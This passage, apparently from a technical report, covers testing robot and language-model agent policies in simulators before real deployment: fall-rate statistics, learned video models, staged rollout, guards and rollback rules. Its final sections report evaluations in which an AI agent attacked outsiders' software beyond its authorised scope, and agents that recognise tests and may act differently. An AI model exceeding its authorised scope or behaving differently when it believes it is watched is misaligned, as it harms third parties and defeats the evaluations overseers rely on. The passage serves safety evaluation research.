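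Other measures of ranking share this weakness. *SimFoundry* (2026), which tests simulated scenes as substitutes for real ones, adds mean maximum rank violation because Pearson correlation doesn't directly check the order of the policies. This measure compares each policy with those the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real score. It then averages these differences over all policies. For the three policies above, the measure is zero, its best possible value.

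The owners may be unable to calculate a correlation for falls. If none of the older policies fell in the building, their real fall rates are all zero, so the correlation is undefined. Researchers therefore usually compare success rates, which can hide the failures that matter most. Aljalbout and colleagues note that two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness and that some of their failures may be critical.

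A more relevant check is to compare the number of falls the model predicts with the number in real recordings. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 falls per 1,000 episodes for an older policy, and the owners have 300 real episodes of it. If the model is right, there is only about a 1% chance of two or more falls, so that result would be strong evidence against the model. Seeing no falls would prove little, because even if the real rate were ten times the model's, there would be a 22% chance of no falls in 300 episodes. The owners may therefore need far fewer episodes to detect a bad model than to confirm a good one.

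### Learning where a simulator can be trusted

A single correlation doesn't show where the simulator is more or less accurate. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) uses a walking robot to introduce the transferability approach, an attempt to learn which behaviours the simulator gets right.

One research team scored a four-legged robot by the distance it walked in 10 seconds, using a controller with two adjustable numbers. When an evolutionary algorithm chose the numbers in simulation, the best controllers walked an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the real robot. The researchers then ran 5,500 experiments in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot to map how the score depended on the two numbers. The maps looked very different, but in one region the robot walked more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and in reality. Many of the controllers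 that did well only in simulation relied on slipping feet or unstable movements.

Nobody would run 5,500 real experiments for each new task, so the approach estimates the map from about ten:

1. Describe each simulated behaviour with a few numbers. Mouret and colleagues used the distance walked, the average height of the robot's centre, and its final heading.
2. After every 20 rounds of the search, test one candidate on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest.
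3. Measure how closely its real path matches its simulated one.
4. Estimate the match for untested candidates by averaging the tested ones, giving more weight to those with similar behaviour.
5. Search for candidates with both a high simulated score and a high predicted match. At the end, choose the highest score among those whose predicted match exceeds a threshold.

The resulting controllers walked about as far in reality as in simulation, and significantly further on the real robot than controllers from the other methods, which included searching directly on the robot and adjusting a simulated controller after transfer. They were not the best possible controllers in either environment. Mouret and colleagues argue that learning where a simulator fails is easier than learning the correct physics, because a simple rule such as "fast, jerky walking doesn't transfer" may be enough.

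For the delivery robot, the descriptions could include its speed near the stairwell, how hard it brakes, and how close it comes to the edge. If the simulator has matched reality only for gentle braking, the owners should distrust a new policy that brakes hard at the last moment, even if it never falls in simulation. The real trials could come from older policies and from braking tests away from the stairs.

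Ten trials can reveal behaviours that the simulator regularly gets wrong. But a fall that happens in 1% of crossings would probably not appear in any of them, and the predicted match would then be high even for a policy that sometimes falls. The estimate also has no confidence bound, so the owners can use it to reject policies but not to certify a catastrophe rate.

### Learned video models as evaluators

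Simulating every building takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to test policies in learned models that generate video. The policy sees a generated image and chooses an action, and the model generates the next image. Recent examples include WorldGym, WorldEval and dWorldEval, which estimate how well policies perform and compare their rankings. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that some researchers have reported encouraging agreement with real success rates. But they ask whether policies fail in the video model in the same way as in the environment it imitates, which is closer to what the robot's owners need to know.

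They compared video models with three reference environments:

| Environment | Tasks | Policies per task | Reference episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
| LIBERO, a simulator of a single robot arm | 10 | 3 | 1,500 |
| G1, a real humanoid robot | 2 | 4 | 400 |

In both simulators, three of the policies were versions of π₀.₅, a robot policy that follows written instructions. They were fine-tuned on all, half or a fifth of the available data. RoboTwin had two more policies, LingBot-VLA-v2 and FastWAM. The humanoid used four versions of a policy called Kairos for each of its two tasks, sweeping up rubbish and putting clothes in a basket.

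The seven video models were Ctrl-World, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, BWM, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, A2World and DW05. BWM ran only on RoboTwin. The researchers fine-tuned each model on expert demonstrations from the environment it had to imitate. They used two language models that can process video to classify each generated episode as a success or failure, and a person settled disagreements. Human experts then classified the failures.

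A planning failure meant choosing the wrong object, goal or order of steps, while an execution failure meant attempting the right step but doing it incorrectly. The researchers also recorded the stage where each episode went wrong. The table shows how well each model preserved the differences between the five RoboTwin policies. The last column gives each model's average error in how often the policies had planning and execution failures.

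| Model | Correlation for success rate | Correlation for planning failures | Correlation for execution failures | Correlation for failure stage | Error in failure frequency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.456 | 0.348 | 0.052 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.142 | −0.004 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.095 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 0.353 | −0.086 | −0.061 | 21.1 |
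| BWM | 0.039 | −0.121 | 0.143 | 0.045 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 0.008 | 0.038 | −0.046 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 0.102 | −0.306 | −0.123 | 22.4 |
| RoboTwin, run again | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.831 | 0.903 | 6.1 |

The last row comes from running the same policies in RoboTwin a second time, so chance alone doesn't explain the poor results. DW05 was the best at comparing success rates, but it could show almost nothing about where different policies went wrong. A2World had some success with planning failures and none with execution failures. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of RoboTwin episodes. In DreamDojo this happened in 6% of episodes, and the most common failure was putting a block down in the wrong place.

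A video model can predict the overall failure rate correctly and still get the catastrophe rate wrong, because catastrophes are only one type of failure. For example, it could correctly predict that the delivery robot fails on 5% of its deliveries, but show every failure as a late arrival when some are falls.

### Small changes that cause sudden failures

*WorldFailBench* also tested whether the video models could predict when a small change in the scene would make a policy fail. In each simulator, the researchers found 60 pairs of similar scenes in which an object's position, angle or size differed slightly and the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then measured the rates again with new episodes, so that lucky results from the search wouldn't count.

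On RoboTwin, the best video model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for angle and 76% for size. Running RoboTwin again gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. The models underestimated the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut LingBot-VLA-v2's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

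A wet floor near the stairwell is this kind of change. A video model that understated its effect would make the delivery robot look safer than it is. A video model could also predict too many failures. In one LIBERO task, DreamDojo predicted that the policies would fail at the first grasp in 98% to 100% of episodes, compared with 18% to 36% in the simulator. The owners therefore can't correct for a consistent bias or assume that a video model is cautious.

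On the real humanoid, the video models' accuracy depended on the task. For sweeping, A2World's correlations were 0.51 for type of failure and 0.47 for stage of failure, but for collecting clothes they were −0.21 and 0.05. These figures are rough because each is based on only four versions of a policy, and the researchers didn't repeat the real episodes to measure the effect of chance.

The benchmark covers dropped objects and unfinished tasks, not catastrophes. The real policies succeeded in only 28% to 78% of episodes, so failures were common enough to study. A video model would have far fewer examples to learn from if a failure happened once in 1,000 episodes. Training on expert demonstrations, which contain few mistakes, may be part of the problem, but the researchers didn't test this.

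### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Statistical methods can use real trials to correct a simulator's average error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with a technique called prediction-powered inference. The researchers draw a large number of situations at random, run the policy in simulation in all of them, and run it on the real robot in a small random subset. Let f(X) be the simulated result in situation X and Y(X) the real one. With N situations that have only a simulated result and n that have both, the estimate is

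$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y(X_i) - f(X_i)\right]$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second corrects it by the average difference in the paired trials. The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, but it requires a simulated copy of each real situation.

The method works well for common outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 90% of real trials, and the simulated and real results disagree in 4% of pairs, equally often in each direction. With 300 pairs and a very large number of simulated trials, the estimate would be as precise as one from 675 real trials alone.

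*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same technique to evaluate robot arms, with a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials as long as the scores are bounded. Adding simulated trials narrows the interval, but only to a limit that depends on how much the differences in the paired trials vary.

For rare falls, that floor is too high. Suppose the robot falls in 0.2 of every 1,000 simulated episodes and never falls in 300 paired trials. The estimated real rate is then also 0.2 in 1,000, but the real robot may still sometimes fall when the simulated one doesn't. By the same calculation as for clean runs in the model, 300 clean pairs rule out only rates of such falls above about 1%, which is ten times the tolerated rate. A million more simulated episodes wouldn't lower that limit. The paired trials also have to use the policy under test, so for version 4 they can't begin until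 its first supervised drives.

Clean recordings of the older policy have the same limit. At 20 deliveries a day, collecting 300 recordings takes 15 days, and collecting the 2,995 needed for a limit of 0.1% takes 150 days. The result still applies only to the older policy.

Measuring stopping distances can give more information than counting falls in the same number of trials. Suppose the new policy always starts braking 3 metres from the edge, and in 30 braking tests on a wet floor the robot stops after 2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The edge is five standard deviations beyond the average stopping point. If stopping distances followed a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation, the robot would go over the edge about 3 times in 10 million. But 30 tests can't show that the normal distribution holds that far from the average, and stopping distances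 with a failed brake or spilled oil would follow a different distribution.

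## The first real actions and the decision to go back

Suppose version 4 of the delivery robot's policy has passed its tests in the model, and the model matches the recordings and the braking tests. The owners can still limit the danger of the first real drives. The robot might start with slow drives far from the stairs, then drive past the stairwell with a barrier across it, and only later pass the open stairwell. Each step needs its own evidence, and the owners should decide before the first drive which results would make them return the policy to the model.

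### Limits that loosen as evidence accumulates

A robot that moves gently usually does less damage when something goes wrong. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, built a rule on this for a robot arm by limiting its torque, the turning force of its motors. Let p_u be the share of time steps in which the arm breaks a safety condition, and T the torque limit. They assume that the worst possible damage is proportional to T. In suitable units, expected damage then stays within a budget D if

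$$p_u\,T \le D$$

The limit changes after every round of real training:

1. Run the policy under the current limit and measure p_u.
2. Update the policy.
3. Estimate how much p_u could rise. One allowance, Δ₁, is the probability that the policy asks for more torque than the old limit. Another, Δ₂, is the largest share of its action probabilities that the update is likely to have moved.
4. Set the new limit to D / (p_u + Δ₁ + Δ₂), but never raise it by more than 5% at once.

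Both allowances treat every changed action as unsafe. With the settings the researchers used for real training, Δ₂ is about 0.126. If D is 0.5, p_u is 5% and Δ₁ is 3%, the formula gives a limit of 2.4 newton-metres. If p_u then rises to 20%, the limit drops to 1.4, so the arm is restricted further as soon as it behaves worse.

Held and colleagues trained an arm to swirl a cup without tipping it. In simulated tests with altered masses and damping, their method kept expected damage within the budget, while an arm with a fixed high torque limit exceeded it. Removing either allowance also led to violations. On a real PR2 robot with a cup full of almonds, their method spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in 8.3 minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits.

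If the starting limit is below D, expected damage stays within the budget even if every step is unsafe. The real test lacked this safeguard because the arm had so much friction that the researchers started with a limit of 1.8, while D was 1.3.

The delivery robot's owners could limit speed in a similar way. Halving the speed from 1 metre per second cuts the stopping distance on a wet floor from 2 metres to half a metre, so falls become less likely. But a slow robot still drops down the same stairs, so the harm doesn't shrink in proportion to the limit, and the early drives need a barrier as well. The owners should also freeze the policy at each stage, because an allowance of 12.6 percentage points for a single update is useless when the tolerated rate is 0.1%.

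### A protective policy near danger

A speed limit slows the robot everywhere, even where moving faster would be safe. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) instead trained two policies in simulation. The task policy makes the robot walk as fast as it can, and the protective policy is trained only to keep it from falling. A third network estimates how safe the robot would be if the task policy took one more action and the protective policy then took over.

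When this estimate drops below a threshold κ_task, the protective policy takes control. The task policy gets control back once the estimate rises above a second threshold, κ_protect. With a single threshold, the robot often switched rapidly between the policies and ended up in states unfamiliar to both.

The researchers set the thresholds in the new environment by trial:

1. Start with both thresholds at 1, which leaves the protective policy in charge.
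2. Lower κ_task a little after each trial until a trial is unsafe, then raise it by one step.
3. Lower κ_protect in the same way until a second unsafe trial.
4. Keep the thresholds that gave the best performance.

The search therefore involves at most two unsafe trials. The method depends on the protective policy working better than the task policy in unfamiliar conditions, which Yu and colleagues checked for three robots. The protective policy kept the robot safe for 75% to 100% of the maximum episode length on average, compared with 15% to 30% for the task policy. On a four-legged robot, the combined policy scored 1,282, compared with 475 for a policy trained only with domain randomisation. A more flexible search for the thresholds reached 1,616, but with about ten failed trials. All of these tests used another simulation as the new environment.

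The limit of two unsafe trials applies only to the search, and each setting of the thresholds gets only one trial. A setting that makes the robot fall in 1% of episodes would pass its trial 99% of the time. The delivery robot's owners can't accept two falls, so they would have to define an unsafe trial as something milder, such as touching the barrier. The published procedure records a trial's score before checking whether it was safe, so it could still select thresholds from a fast but unsafe run. The owners should reject the thresholds from any unsafe trial, however well it scored.

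### Looking ahead before each action

Saunders and colleagues' blocker judged one action at a time, which works when the agent can avoid a catastrophe at the last moment. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, extended the idea to dangers that the agent has to avoid several steps earlier. Their method, MBHI, uses four learned models of the environment and four blockers. Before each action, it works as follows:

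1. Starting from the current state, run the policy for C steps in each learned model.
2. Have every blocker estimate the probability of catastrophe at every imagined step.
3. Average the estimates for each step, and take the highest average:

$$p = \max_{1 \le c \le C}\ \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} B_i\!\left(s^{\,j}_{c-1},\, a^{\,j}_{c-1},\, s^{\,j}_{c}\right)$$

4. If p is below a threshold, carry out the policy's action.
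5. Otherwise, use the learned models to search for a sequence of actions that earns reward while staying away from danger. Carry out its first action, then check again.

Here B_i is the estimate from blocker i, and the states and actions come from the run in model j.

The researchers tested MBHI on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a sliding puck had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. One puck could stop immediately, but the other needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed. A version of Saunders and colleagues' method without the look-ahead protected only the quick-stopping puck, while MBHI came close to zero catastrophes with both. The researchers set C separately for each task, between 1 and 10 steps. Making C longer than necessary brought little further benefit.

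MBHI's weakness is that its predictions come from the kind of learned model whose accuracy is in doubt. Suppose the delivery robot's policy starts braking 1 metre from the stairs, and the look-ahead uses a model of dry floors. The imagined robot stops with half a metre to spare, so the blockers detect no danger. On a wet floor, the real robot has 53 centimetres left after its first half-second of braking and needs another 1.5 metres to stop, so no replacement action can save it. A longer look-ahead wouldn't help, because the imagined robot has already stopped.

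Averaging the models' predictions makes this worse. The threshold was 0.96 or 0.99, so if three models predict a collision with certainty and the fourth predicts none, the average is only 0.75 and the action goes ahead. The highest estimate is a better choice than the average for owners who care more about missed falls than false alarms.

Xu and colleagues also let the agent take 100,000 random steps before they first trained the learned models, which would take the delivery robot 500 episodes. The robot's owners would have to fit the models to existing recordings instead. Near the stairwell, they may do better with a simple rule based on the wet-floor braking tests, such as braking fully whenever the robot is closer to the edge than its wet stopping distance plus a margin.

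### Recovery policies on real robots

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, tested a similar look-ahead on a real robot arm to reduce failures that a person has to fix, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. They trained a task policy on demonstrations of successful attempts and a recovery policy on demonstrations of escapes from near-failures. They also trained a model on demonstrations of successes and failures to predict the risk over the next few steps. During further training on the robot, which updated only the task policy, the recovery policy chose the action whenever the predicted risk exceeded a threshold.

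The researchers built FailureBench, a simulated benchmark with four tasks. The arm has to push a puck without leaving a workspace, knock a ball into a goal without losing it, push a fragile object round a wall, or push an object past a vase. Across a million training steps, their method averaged 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than the same algorithm without protection. They also tried replacing the learned model with a simpler network that predicts long-term risk directly, and the recovery policy with planning in the learned model.

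| Task | Failure episodes, full method | With the simpler risk network | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Ball into a goal | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push round a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The vase results varied so much between runs that the differences there may be due to chance. The rolling ball gives the clearest evidence that demonstrated escapes can work better than escapes planned in a learned model, as MBHI's are. But even the full method failed hundreds or thousands of times on every task.

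The real arm had to push an object around a wall, push one past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball on uneven artificial turf. Each method had 50 training episodes per task, and collecting the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes for each. Failures fell by 73.1% on average, but Li and colleagues counted time steps in failure rather than episodes with a failure, so one ball rolling away could count several times. If the delivery robot's falls dropped by the same proportion, a rate of 10 in 1,000 would become 2.7 in 1,000, still above the tolerated rate.

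The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance, which matches the average gain over each protected policy's starting score. By the same calculation, the unprotected algorithm gained 15.0%, although it started lower on all three tasks and finished lower on two. The recovery policy therefore didn't prevent learning, but these results don't show that it sped learning up.

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, keep an earlier policy available instead of training a separate one for recovery. They first train a cautious policy on recordings, with the help of a learned model, and freeze it. A new policy then learns in the real environment. At each step both policies propose an action, and a program chooses between them at random, with probabilities proportional to

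$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\frac{\text{predicted reward}}{\text{maximum reward}} - \frac{\text{predicted cost}}{\text{maximum cost}}\right]\right)$$

The setting α controls how random the choice is. If the term in square brackets is 5α higher for one action than for the other, the program still picks the lower-scoring action about once in 150 steps. The formula also lets a high reward make up for a high cost, but the delivery robot's owners have ruled out that trade-off for falls. They would need the program to apply a strict limit on predicted risk before it chooses an action this way.

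Cao and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles missing from its recordings. In one task, the arm collided in 60% of tests before the extra training, 40% during it and 20% afterwards, while its success rate rose from 20% to 50%. The final collision rate is based on 4 collisions in 20 tests, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 40%. This is useful progress for an arm that can survive a collision, but a robot would need much stronger evidence before driving past open stairs.

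### Monitoring without examples of failure

In his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that reliability depends partly on systems that operate around a policy. One of these, Sentinel, runs two monitors at once. It needs a description of the task and some successful runs, but no examples of failure.

One monitor looks for erratic behaviour. Many recent robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. If the policy's probabilities for the overlapping actions change much more than they did in successful runs, the monitor raises a warning. The other monitor is a language model that can interpret video, and it checks whether the robot is making progress or has stalled or started to drift away from its task.

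Together they detected more than 97% of failures in simulated and real tests. The policies in these tests had learned by imitating people, not by reinforcement learning. Agia also counts a failure as detected if a warning comes at any point in the episode. A late warning is still useful if a robot has stalled, but not if the delivery robot is already falling down the stairs. A policy that confidently brakes too late might trigger neither monitor, since its plans are consistent and it makes good progress until it falls.

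### How much a guard can lower the fall rate

Call any system that takes over from the policy near danger a guard. If the policy alone would fall in a share p of episodes, and the guard fails to prevent a share m of those falls, the remaining rate is

$$p_{\text{guarded}} = p \times m$$

A guard that prevents 90% of falls cuts a fall rate of 1% to 0.1%, the delivery robot's tolerated rate, and could save a lot of testing. The owners need 299 real episodes in which the robot never touches the barrier to rule out an unguarded fall rate above 1%. They also need 29 dangerous approaches, all of which the guard stops, to rule out a miss rate above 10%. They can test each claim at 95% confidence because the robot has to pass both tests. The 299 episodes take 15 days, while showing a fall rate below 0.1% directly would take 150.

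The calculation works only if m is the guard's miss rate in the dangerous situations that this policy gets into. Suppose the policy already brakes well on dry floors, and all its real danger comes from wet ones. The owners stage 100 dangerous approaches, 90 on dry floors and 10 on wet ones, and the guard stops all the dry ones and none of the wet ones. In this test the guard seems to prevent 90% of falls, but in real use it prevents none, and the rate stays at 1%.

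A guard and a policy that rely on the same model are especially likely to share a mistake like this. If the policy is trained alongside the guard, it may also drift towards whatever the guard misses, as the Road Runner agent did. The owners should freeze both before testing them. They should take the 29 approaches from situations where the policy actually gets into trouble, including simulated failures on wet floors that they can recreate at the barrier.

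The owners could arrange the first drives like this:

| Stage | Speed limit | Stairwell | Guard | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m/s | Not on the route | On | 50 |
| 2 | 0.5 m/s | On the route, behind a barrier | On | 50 |
| 3 | 1 m/s | On the route, behind a barrier | Recording only | 299 |
| 4 | 1 m/s | Open, with the stairs closed to people | On | 50 |

In stage 3, the guard records when it would have taken over but leaves the policy in control, so the owners can measure the unguarded rate. The barrier should be hard for the robot's camera to see, because the policy may drive differently if it detects the barrier. The robot moves on to stage 4 only if the guard has also passed its 29 tests. If the guarded rate is then at most 1 in 1,000, the chance of a fall during stage 4 is at most 4.9%.

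### When to go back

Given that 4.9%, one fall in the first 50 real episodes is strong evidence that the policy does not meet the limit.

How much a fall in the first 50 episodes should change the owners' minds depends on what they believed before. Suppose they thought there was a 90% chance that the true rate was 1 fall in 1,000 episodes and a 10% chance that it was 1 in 100. A policy with the higher rate has a 39% chance of falling at least once in 50 episodes, so after a fall the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to 47%. At those odds, the robot should not keep driving past an open stairwell. A fall would be weaker evidence over a longer period, since a policy exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of falling at least once in 1,000 episodes, but the owners should still stop and investigate.

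Fifty episodes without a fall are much weaker evidence that the policy is safe. A policy that falls in one of every 100 episodes on average would complete 50 without a fall 61% of the time. Waiting for a fall is therefore a poor way to find out that the policy is unsafe, and it means letting the policy fall at least once.

Near misses are more common than falls, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose a near miss means stopping less than half a metre from the edge, and the model predicts one in every 100 episodes. If the model is right, the chance of three or more in 50 episodes is 1.4%. If the real rate is one in ten, the chance is 89%. Interventions by the guard are informative for the same reason. A guard that prevents 90% of falls intervenes nine times, on average, for every fall it misses.

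Prediction errors can give an even earlier warning, because the owners can compare the model with reality at every step. If a dry-floor model is usually off by 1 centimetre, and it is off by 9 centimetres after the first half-second of braking on a wet floor, the problem is obvious at once. A robot that began braking 3 metres from the edge still has 2.5 metres left at that point and needs only 1.5 metres to stop.

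The owners have to set the threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms. If the robot spends 10 steps of each episode near the stairwell, a 50-episode trial contains 500 such steps. If ordinary errors exceed the threshold once in 10,000 steps, the chance of a false alarm during the trial is about 5%.

The robot's rule for going back could then be:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A fall, or contact with the barrier | Return to the model |
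| Three near misses or guard interventions within 50 episodes | Return to the model |
| A prediction error above the threshold near the stairwell | Stop the drive and repeat the manoeuvre away from the stairs. Return to the model if the error recurs |

When a policy goes back to the simulated model, the older policy takes over the deliveries while the owners find the cause, correct the model and train again. The new version then has to repeat every test and stage. The torque limit and the protective thresholds also tighten after unsafe behaviour, but tightening them does not retrain the policy in the model, which is necessary if the robot learned to brake on the wrong kind of floor.

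### When to refit the model

Every drive produces new real data, but refitting the model with that data changes the environment in which the policy trains. It also changes any guard that uses the model to look ahead. The owners then have to repeat their tests of the policy and the guard.

Published methods differ on whether to keep updating the models during real training. Xu and colleagues update their learned models after every step, and Cao and colleagues after every completed run. Li and colleagues keep both the learned model and the recovery policy fixed, and say they had too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy. For the delivery robot, fixed models make more sense during a trial, because the owners are trying to measure the safety of one combination of policy and guard.

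A refit is justified when the same kind of error keeps occurring under the same conditions and the owners have enough data to correct it. Falls rarely provide enough data. One fall in 50 episodes is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, so it can show that the model is wrong without showing what the right probability is. Stopping distances are much more informative. If they vary by 20 centimetres from one wet-floor test to the next, ten tests measure the average to within about 6 centimetres, which is far smaller than the dry-floor model's error of 1.5 metres. That is enough to correct the average braking force, but not to predict a rare brake failure.

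The new data can also mislead, because early drives are slow and careful. A model fitted mainly to them may get worse at predicting what happens at full speed. In Cao and colleagues' simulated tests, recordings with too much safe behaviour led to policies that scored well but often broke the safety limit. Xu and colleagues store safe and unsafe experience separately and draw equally from both during training, so that rare dangers aren't lost among thousands of ordinary steps. The robot's owners should likewise keep the old recordings, and hold back some of the new ones to check that the refitted model predicts better on wet floors and no worse on dry ones.

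If the errors have no clear pattern, refitting may just hide them. The owners would then do better to treat the conditions where the errors occur as unknown in the pessimistic model, or keep the robot away from those conditions.

### Sending out policies that explore

Sometimes the best policy from a simulator fails in the real world and produces little data useful for fixing it. A robot that misses an object every time, for example, learns almost nothing about how the object moves. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang et al., 2024) suggests using the simulator to train a set of exploratory policies that reach a wide variety of situations instead. The agent then learns its task from the data these policies collect in the real world. Exploring often takes less precision than succeeding at the task, so an exploratory policy can still be useful when the simulator is slightly wrong.

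The researchers proved that this can greatly reduce the number of real episodes needed under certain conditions. The real and simulated environments must have the same states, actions and rewards, and their transition probabilities must have a compact mathematical structure. Policies in the simulator must also be able to reach a wide enough range of situations. The number of real episodes needed then grows only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem, while direct transfer, or simple random exploration without a simulator, can require exponentially many.

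They also tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to push a puck. Learning from exploratory policies solved the task in all six trials, while directly transferring the simulator's best policy failed in all six. If the methods were equally good, the chance of all six successes going to the exploratory method would be 1 in 924.

Wagenmaker and colleagues measure success by reward and don't limit catastrophes while the agent explores. A policy that tries to reach every kind of situation would eventually reach the top stair. The delivery robot's owners could use exploratory policies in a closed corridor far from the stairwell, where the robot could brake at different speeds, with different loads and on different floor surfaces. These tests would supply the wet-floor data missing from its careful deliveries, and a skid would delay the robot by only a few minutes.

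## Language-model agents trained and tested in simulated environments

A language model produces text. In a language-model agent, a program carries out some of that text as commands, for example to open a web page, edit a file or send an email. Suppose the delivery robot's owners want such an agent to run their booking system. They can let it practise on a copy of the booking website with invented customers, but they eventually have to decide whether to connect it to the real site, where it could delete bookings or send customers' addresses to strangers.

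Much of the robot's procedure also applies to language-model agents. The policy is the language model plus the program that runs it, and an episode is one task. The owners can define a catastrophe, such as any change to a system outside the booking website, and measure the share of episodes in which it happens. They can also widen access in stages, starting with permission to read bookings but not change them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar progression from sealed research environments to use by employees and then public release, with a safety review before each move.

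The simulated model is much harder to build for a language-model agent than for the robot, which can only drive, turn and brake. An agent with a command line can try almost anything, so its model must respond believably to commands that nobody anticipated. The start states are also harder to choose. The owners can estimate how often a corridor will be wet, but they have no comparable list of the requests, files and half-finished tasks an agent might be given.

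### Simulated tools and the choice of scenarios

A simulated environment can handle open-ended actions by having a second language model make up the response to each command. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, did this in September 2026 in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on and earlier attempts had failed, and told them which networks they could attack. They were testing whether the agents would attempt a supply-chain attack on an outsider, which means trying to plant malicious code in someone else's open-source software. The agents couldn't reach any real network, and the researchers turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

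A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs reached their time limit partway through an attack, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

A language model generated the 100 scenarios after being told what tends to provoke attacks on outsiders, so these figures don't estimate how often Astra would attack them in ordinary use. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early tests, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When Souly and colleagues added a sentence to the start state saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the same policy attacked in 4 of 49 runs (8%).

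OpenAI's own tests ranked the two language models in the opposite order. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol on everyday coding but worse in a hacking exercise where every permitted method has failed. The booking system's owners would need to know how often the agent exceeds its authorised scope on ordinary requests and, separately, on tasks it can't complete legitimately, because a combined average could hide a high rate on the second.

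### When an agent recognises a test

The owners hid the stairwell barrier from the robot's camera in case the policy drove differently when it detected the barrier. A language-model agent can detect much subtler signs of a test, such as an exam-style question or a customer with an implausible name.

Let r_test be the share of simulated episodes that the agent treats as tests, and r_real the share of real episodes that it treats as tests. If its catastrophe rate is a when it takes the episode for a test and b when it doesn't, then

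$$p_{\text{model}} = r_{\text{test}}\,a + (1 - r_{\text{test}})\,b \qquad p_{\text{real}} = r_{\text{real}}\,a + (1 - r_{\text{real}})\,b$$

Suppose a is 1 in 10,000, b is 1 in 100, and the agent treats 99% of simulated episodes and 5% of real ones as tests. The rate is then about 0.2 in 1,000 in simulation and 9.5 in 1,000 in the real world. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the agent would pass in simulation but have a real rate more than nine times the limit, even if the simulation were perfect in every other way. Running more simulated episodes would tighten the confidence bound on the simulated rate, but would not bring that rate closer to the real one.

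The 99% and 5% are close to figures that OpenAI researchers have measured. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of GPT-5.2 at work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of recordings from standard tests as tests, and 5.38% of recordings from real use. This shows what a language model can detect when asked, which is not the same as what affects its behaviour. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in only 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, and in 0.018% of cases in real use.

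Souly and colleagues found signs that an agent may behave worse when it recognises a test, the opposite of the usual worry. In its written reasoning, Astra sometimes gave flaws in the simulation as grounds for attacking, which would make the attack rate measured in simulation too high. But the reasoning was not a reliable guide. Astra once dismissed a string as fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when it did have 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. The researchers think recognising the simulation may have led to some of the attacks, but they can't say how many.

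The owners therefore don't know which way the error goes and can't just add a safety margin in one direction. They could discard every episode in which the agent mentions a test, but the remaining episodes may be unusual, and the agent may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### How well simulated failures predicted real ones

Williams and colleagues reduced the problem by starting from real use. Their method has four steps:

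1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current language model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new language model write the next reply.
3. Count each kind of misbehaviour in the replies, using another language model as the judge.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare the rates.

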